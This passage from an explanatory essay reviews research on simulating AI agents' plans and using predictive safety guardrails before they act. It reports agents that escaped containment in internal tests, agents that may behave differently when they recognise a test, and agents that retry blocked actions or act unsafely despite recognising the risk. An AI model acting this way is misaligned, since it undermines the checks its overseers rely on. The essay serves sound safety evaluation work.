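Checking stated conditions preserves the most useful work, but it misses dangers that nobody wrote a condition for. Version checks catch some of those dangers but also block many harmless writes. On a busy server, a version check could repeatedly stop plan C because of irrelevant log entries. Zheng and colleagues chose the mix of harmless and harmful changes, so the percentages don't predict how often this would happen in practice.

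One of the five dangers was a new job that began to depend on some data after the agent had found that nothing used it. All three guards allowed the deletion in every trial, because the dependence was recorded in a different table and the data's own version number hadn't changed. Adding a check for new dependants helped only if the new job had already finished registering. When registration and deletion overlapped, the deletion still went ahead in all 100 trials. Making both programs first take the same lock, which only one can hold at a time, prevented this in every trial and added about 0.2 milliseconds.

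On the file server, the payroll job would similarly have to mark the folder as in use before reading it, and the deletion could not go ahead while the folder was marked. This takes little computing time, but someone has to know that the payroll job uses the folder and change the job accordingly.

The check and the write also have to be one indivisible step. When Zheng and colleagues forced a change into the gap between a separate check and the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe, the same rate as with no check. Under more natural timing, the gap was so short that at most 0.2% were unsafe. A check that takes two seconds leaves far more time for a change to happen than one that takes a fraction of a millisecond.

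After a stale action is blocked, the agent may try again. In a further test where no retry was safe, agents retried 48.2% of the time when they learned only that the version had changed and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value. These were small models, and stronger ones may react more sensibly even to a vague message. Either way, the guard has to check every new attempt, and a specific reason such as "payroll is using this folder" is more useful than "state changed".

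### Effects of the simulation itself

A simulation can affect the outside world before the agent commits to a plan. *Atomix*, by Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, holds back emails until commit but makes reversible bookings immediately and cancels them if the plan is not chosen. An agent comparing three holiday plans this way would reserve three hotels and then cancel two, possibly for a fee. Before the cancellations, another guest may have found one of those two hotels full.

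*Ghost Tool Calls* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) shows that looking something up can reveal private information even if the agent abandons the plan that needed it. In the paper's example, a user asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. The agent searches for tenant law, which it uses in its answer. To save time, it has also searched for vacant apartments, eviction law and loan rates, but it uses none of those results. The search companies have still received the queries, which suggest that the user may be facing eviction and short of money.

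For an observer $i$, such as a search company, the extra exposure is

$$\Delta_i = O_i(S) \setminus O_i(C)$$

where $S$ is the sequence of all calls that the agent issued, $C$ contains only those that it ended up using, and $O_i$ is what the observer can see of each. The symbol $\setminus$ means "without". Deleting the losing branch doesn't reduce $\Delta_i$, because the observer already has its own record.

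The main experiment used 30 invented tasks, each with a hidden sensitive topic. Claude Opus 4.7 saw what a provider would see and tried to pick the topic from a list. It succeeded 44% of the time when it saw only the calls the agent used, and 97% when it also saw the abandoned ones. Limiting early calls to tools that only read data left the rate at 97%, as did cleaning up the records afterwards. Replacing sensitive search terms with general ones before sending them lowered it to 53%, and using a local substitute for the outside service lowered it to 42%.

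The leak rate depends heavily on the test. With 150 tasks and a longer list of topics, it was 10% without protection, 3% with general search terms and 0% with local substitutes. In practice, software also has to recognise which terms are sensitive, and the prototype's automatic labelling did this poorly. But the basic argument doesn't depend on these figures, because nobody can take back a query once a provider has received it.

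These experiments concern calls made early to save time, but the same applies to calls made while comparing plans. If simulating one candidate plan for the file server involves searching a storage company's website for ways to recover deleted payroll records, the company may infer that something has gone wrong with payroll, even if the agent then chooses plan C. Trying ten candidates means more such queries. The simulator can use a local stand-in or postpone the lookup until the agent has chosen a plan, but then it has to predict the answer.

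Isolation can also fail completely. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, citing reports by OpenAI and METR, describes agents that escaped containment during internal tests and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test, so good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of how it will behave in a live run where it chooses its actions again.

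## Whether checking consequences first makes agents safer

Simulation could prevent harm even if the five premises are doubtful, because a flawed forecast could still stop many bad actions. Testing this requires experiments that compare agents with and without forecasts. The most detailed are in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, by Weixiang Zhao, Zhihao Liu and colleagues. They tested guardrails that forecast the consequences of a single action, so their results are only indirect evidence about simulating whole plans.

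### Three ways to use a forecast

In these experiments, an agent proposes an action and a language model predicts whether it would break a safety rule, now or later in the task. In the main tests, the same model did both jobs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared three settings:

1. No prediction. The agent acts on its own judgment.
2. Optional prediction. The agent can request a forecast before it acts, and decides for itself what to do with the answer.
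3. Enforced check. A gate obtains a forecast for every eligible action. If the predicted risk is too high, the gate blocks the action and returns the reasons. The agent then proposes another action, which goes through the same check.

Suppose an agent is about to publish a report that still contains people's private details. Without predictions, it may not notice them. If predictions are optional, it may request one, receive a warning and publish anyway. If the check is enforced and the prediction is correct, the agent cannot publish the report until it has removed the details.

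The digital tasks came from HarnessAudit, a benchmark of workflows with rules about which tools and data an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety adherence score runs from 0 to 100 and falls with each violation, up to a cap. A separate completion score gives partial credit. The physical tasks came from IS-Bench, a set of simulated household chores. For these chores, the table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent finished the chore and demonstrably passed the safety checks. Each cell lists the results without predictions, with optional predictions and with the enforced check.

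| Agent | Safety adherence, digital | Completion, digital | Safe success, household (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 84.4 / 82.4 | 23.0 / 24.2 / 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 / 88.2 | 20.4 / 20.0 / 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 84.2 / 77.3 | 28.3 / 28.9 / 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 83.3 / 85.2 | 27.5 / 22.0 / 26.0 |

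On the digital tasks, the enforced check raised safety adherence for all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but usually lowered completion. For GPT-5.6-Terra, for example, safety rose 5.8 points and completion fell 4.7 points. Optional predictions helped two agents and hurt the other two. On the household tasks, only Gemini clearly benefited from the enforced check.

Some of these differences are probably noise. GPT-5.6-Terra never requested a forecast on the household tasks, yet its safe success was 5.5 points lower when forecasts were available. The forecasts can't have caused the drop, so it came from either chance or the changed instructions. A fall of a point or two in the household column therefore means very little. Qwen's safety adherence without predictions ranged from 76.8 to 78.8 across three comparisons, so Gemini's gain of 2.7 points on the digital tasks is not convincing on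 its own.

The evidence that optional predictions reduce safety looks stronger for Qwen. Its safety adherence still fell by 5.9 points when Gemini made the predictions instead of Qwen, and by 4.8 points when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. The recorded reasoning suggests this may have happened because agents took a forecast of zero risk as permission. One agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The forecast showed no violation, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule. A few such cases can't show how common the problem is.

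The enforced check also used more tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). The average digital task took about 135,000 tokens without predictions and 850,000 with the check, or 6.3 times as many. On household tasks, the check roughly tripled the number.

### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

Zhao, Liu and colleagues also tested the forecasts separately, by having seven models predict risks in recorded runs. To see why the choice of measure matters, suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky and that two invented predictors give these results:

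| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky actions flagged | 20 | 45 |
| Risky actions missed | 30 | 5 |
| Safe actions flagged | 10 | 95 |
| Safe actions passed | 940 | 855 |
| Accuracy: correct judgments among all actions | 96% | 90% |
| Precision: risky actions among those flagged | 67% | 32% |
| Recall: flagged actions among the risky ones | 40% | 90% |

Predictor 1 is more accurate but misses six times as many risky actions. A predictor that never gave a warning would have 95% accuracy and zero recall. Which predictor is more useful depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Predictor 2 catches 25 more risky actions but raises 85 more false alarms. That is a good trade if each alarm only triggers another simulation. But if every alarm goes to an administrator, they may start approving actions without reading the alarms, because there would be 140 per 1,000 actions.

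Real models differ in the same way. On *CAPSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents in physical surroundings, Qwen3-32B was right 92.6% of the time and recognised 91.8% of the unsafe cases. Gemini-3-pro was right 88.2% of the time but recognised 99.2% of the unsafe cases. If 5% of actions were unsafe and each model's error rates on safe and unsafe cases stayed the same, about 42% of Qwen's warnings and 19% of Gemini's would be correct.

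Zhao, Liu and colleagues likewise found that some models had fairly high accuracy on the recorded runs but missed many risks. They also measured whether a warning named a rule that the action broke, because an agent can only fix a problem it knows about. For example, if a forecast flags plan A for violating a rule on keeping old records, the agent might archive a copy of the folder and delete the original, which satisfies the rule but still breaks payroll.

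The models predicted risks less well further ahead. They made predictions up to six actions ahead on the digital tasks and three on the household tasks. For several models, recall fell sharply after the first action while accuracy hardly changed. Predicting the intermediate steps one by one did not reliably fix this. For Qwen3.5-27B at the sixth action, this method had higher accuracy but lower recall than judging that action directly.

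This decline probably overstates how hard it is to simulate a plan. The models had to predict both what the agent would do next and whether it would be risky, and a warning about the fourth action earned no credit if the violation came at the fifth. A candidate plan lists its actions in advance, so anyone simulating plan C already knows that the restart comes after the compression and only has to predict the effects. The experiment doesn't separate these two sources of error, so it is unclear how much of the decline would remain if the models were given the actions.

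### Warnings that make no sense

If forecasts make agents safer by informing them, corrupting the forecasts should remove the benefit. To test this, Zhao, Liu and colleagues kept the enforced check but altered its feedback. They deleted the explanation, garbled its key words, or replaced it with either unrelated remarks about the workspace or filler of about the same length. In a fifth version, they reversed the entire judgment, so risky actions appeared safe and vice versa.

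When Qwen received unrelated text instead of normal feedback, its safety adherence rose by 3.5 points and its completion fell by 10.5. Zhao, Liu and colleagues conclude that the safety gains don't depend on faithful use of the predictions. However, in the first four versions only the explanation to the agent changed, and the gate still used the original risk judgment to decide what to block. The gate therefore kept stopping the same kinds of action, but the agent no longer received the reason and had to guess at a fix, which would account for the lower completion. For Qwen, then, the explanations mainly helped the agent complete its tasks. With Gemini, unrelated text lowered both scores.

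The next table gives safety adherence first and completion second. Its last row is from another test, in which the feedback came from actually running the action on a copy.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
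| Result from a copy | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Reversed predictions gave every agent its best safety score in this table, probably because most actions are harmless. A reversed gate blocks most of them, and an agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety while completing 4.7% of its work, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

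### Trying each action on a copy

In the copy test, software restored the current state in a separate sandbox, ran the proposed action there and checked the result against the safety rules. Observing the result instead of forecasting it eliminated most prediction errors.

The copy was no better than an ordinary prediction for Qwen, and it hardly changed GLM's results. But Gemini's safety adherence was 10.2 points higher with the copy than with predictions, and its completion rose slightly. The safety gain is much larger than the spread among Qwen's baselines, so the disappointing Qwen result that the paper emphasises doesn't hold for every agent.

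The choice of benchmark may explain why the copy didn't help more. HarnessAudit penalises breaches of permission, such as reading a file the agent has no right to see. Comparing the action with the rule reveals most of these breaches, so a trial run adds little. A copy should be most useful when an action that looks permissible damages something else, as plan A damages payroll.

The test also covered only one action at a time. The remaining violations occurred later in runs whose individual actions had gone through the sandbox, and simulating the complete plan could have included those later actions. The agent did not have several candidate plans to choose from, so the results are not evidence for or against comparing plans.

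### Agents that don't use the simulator well

When forecasts were optional, agents requested them in 25 to 47% of the digital runs and in at most 16% of the household runs. On the digital tasks, agents usually changed their next proposal after a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was 0 to 20%.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, studied the same reluctance with an almost perfect simulator. Nine models played two grid games, navigated rooms and moved objects with a robot arm. Before a real move, a model could try it in a clone of the environment and see the result. The average success rates were as follows for five of the nine models:

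| Model | No simulator (%) | Optional simulator (%) | Required simulation (%) | Runs that used the optional simulator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47 | 48 | 38 | 21 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41 | 43 | 16 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 36 | 30 | 18 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35 | 27 | 23 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37 | 33 | 24 | 22 |

Required simulation lowered the average score for each of the nine models. The test's rules could explain much of this drop, because each run had at most 15 turns and each simulation used one. GPT-5-mini averaged 9.7 required simulations per run, which left about five turns at most for real moves. Simulation is meant to prevent irreversible mistakes, such as stepping into a hole in the game FrozenLake, which ends the run. GPT-5 did better on FrozenLake when simulation was required, at 91% compared with 77% when it wasn't required, but most of the other models did worse.

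The agents also misused the simulation results. Some kept replanning without making progress. Others used the simulator to try to confirm their first idea, and a plausible-looking result strengthened a mistaken belief. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, although the agents may have run more simulations on hard tasks. Qian and colleagues recommend proposing several possibilities, simulating each and choosing the one that best fits the evidence. They didn't test this approach, which is close to comparing candidate plans.

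The five-step procedure avoids part of the problem because software, not the agent, decides when to simulate. The simulations also don't have to use up the agent's turns. But something still has to interpret the results, and if that is a language model, it can make the same mistakes.

### Agents that recognise a risk and act anyway

Even a correct warning may not change what an agent does. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 328 risky runs from tests with simulated tools and derived three questions from each. In one example, which closely resembles plan A, a user with a nearly full disk asks for help, and the agent deletes files without checking whether they matter.

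In the knowledge test, a model read a short summary like this one and had to classify the action as risky or not. In the identification test, it did the same with the full record, including all the tool calls. In the execution test, it took over just before the risky action and had to continue the task itself. The nine models passed the knowledge test at least 98% of the time, the identification test 60 to 88% and the execution test 5 to 26%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 88% of the risks in the records but acted safely in 18% of the same situations.

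The size of the gap depends partly on how the tests were designed. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have passed them all. These tests therefore measure recall but not false alarms. The execution test was also strict, because a model passed only if another language model gave it the highest safety grade. All the situations came from runs that had already gone wrong, so the low pass rates don't show how often agents act unsafely in ordinary work. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

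Tang and colleagues then had a second instance of the same model review each proposed action. The reviewer read an abstract summary of the run because the models judged summaries better than full records. Safety instructions alone raised GPT-4o's pass rate on the execution test from 9% to 54%, and adding the reviewer raised it to 72% while leaving the agent about as helpful. The reviewer did not run the action or have a separate simulator. Some of the benefit of predictive guardrails may therefore come from having the action reviewed at all, rather than from predicting its consequences. A fair test of simulation should include a reviewer that reads the proposed action without simulating it.

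### What the builders of guardrails can answer

DreamGuard's developers, Lin and colleagues, consider forecasting essential because a guard that waits for harm to appear can't prevent it. They agree that forecasts written by a language model use too many tokens per action, so DreamGuard predicts a compact numerical summary instead. Its speed answers that objection, but the objection about missed risks remains unanswered.

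Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose models with a prompt modelled on SafePred. Xiong and colleagues instead trained their guard so that its forecasts would support its safety judgments, and harm rose when they removed the forecasts. A trained guard could well use its predictions better than the general-purpose models did. The digital results also favour a gate over advice, and SafePred, JANUS and DreamGuard all use gates.

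These are reasonable replies, but the strongest evidence for each guard comes from the team that built it. SafePred improved both safety and task completion in its builders' tests, while a similar gate had more mixed results in tests by Zhao, Liu and colleagues. The agents and benchmarks differed, so neither result refutes the other. An independent trial of a trained guard such as JANUS, with and without its forecasts, would be more informative than another test by its builders.

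### No direct test of comparing whole plans

The central proposal is to simulate several complete plans, then execute one chosen by predicted risk and number of operations. No published experiment appears to have done this and measured the resulting harm, though existing work covers parts of it. The agent in *BranchBench* compares complete plans on database branches, but by cost rather than risk. In work by Wan and colleagues, a language model chooses among candidate actions for safety, but it does so by reading them, without simulating them.

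In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), software tries several first actions, along with steps that might follow each one, on separate virtual machines restored to the agent's current state. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best trial. Of 237,709 recorded states, 0.97% differed between the trial and the live machine, for example because an installation that took four seconds live took more than five in the trial. This is encouraging for the first premise, at least on isolated desktops, although the agent never commits to a complete plan.

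*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a small safety test with a robot in a simulator. The robot completed 30.2% of 172 tasks without any safety cost when it looked ahead once near the start of a task, compared with 27.9% without looking ahead. That is a difference of four tasks, which could easily be chance.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, came closest with GuardedAct, a system that repairs faults in online services. A language model proposes several repairs, such as restarting a service or rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each in a simplified replica and calculates its blast radius $B$, which adds up the disruption to connected services, weighted by their traffic. This resembles a count of affected objects more than a count of operations. The system then computes

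$$\mathrm{RC}(a) = 1 - \frac{B(a)}{B_{\max}}\,(1 - r(a))$$

where $B_{\max}$ is the largest blast radius among the current candidates and $r$ is the reversibility of that type of repair, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. If $\mathrm{RC}$ is at least 0.6, the repair runs automatically. Otherwise it goes to a person.

In 500 trials with five kinds of fault, direct execution of the model's repairs disrupted 25.6% of the services that had been working. Limiting the model to five types of repair lowered this to 14.2%, and the full system lowered it to 5.2%. The share of faults repaired rose from 64% with direct execution to 87% with the full system. But the full system also sent 35% of repairs to people. Sending them a random 35% would have lowered disruption from 14.2% to about 9.2%, assuming the people caused none. The simulation therefore seems to have helped select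 the dangerous repairs, unless the people's own choices explain the difference between 9.2% and 5.2%.

Under this formula, $\mathrm{RC}$ can never fall below $r$, so a configuration rollback always runs automatically, however much damage the simulation predicts. If there is only one candidate, its blast radius equals $B_{\max}$, so $\mathrm{RC}$ equals $r$ and the simulation doesn't affect the decision. The score measures damage relative to the other candidates, so it can't replace a fixed limit on acceptable harm.

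Researchers could test whether simulation makes agents safer by giving the same candidate plans to several selection methods: a random choice, a model that reads the plans, a simulation that scores only risk, and a simulation that also counts operations. They would then execute each method's choice in a disposable environment and record both harm and completion. If each method had a separate group of tasks, each group would need about 900 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harm from 5% to 2.5% of tasks. Giving every method the same tasks could reduce that number, because the comparison would then depend only on the tasks where the methods led to different outcomes.
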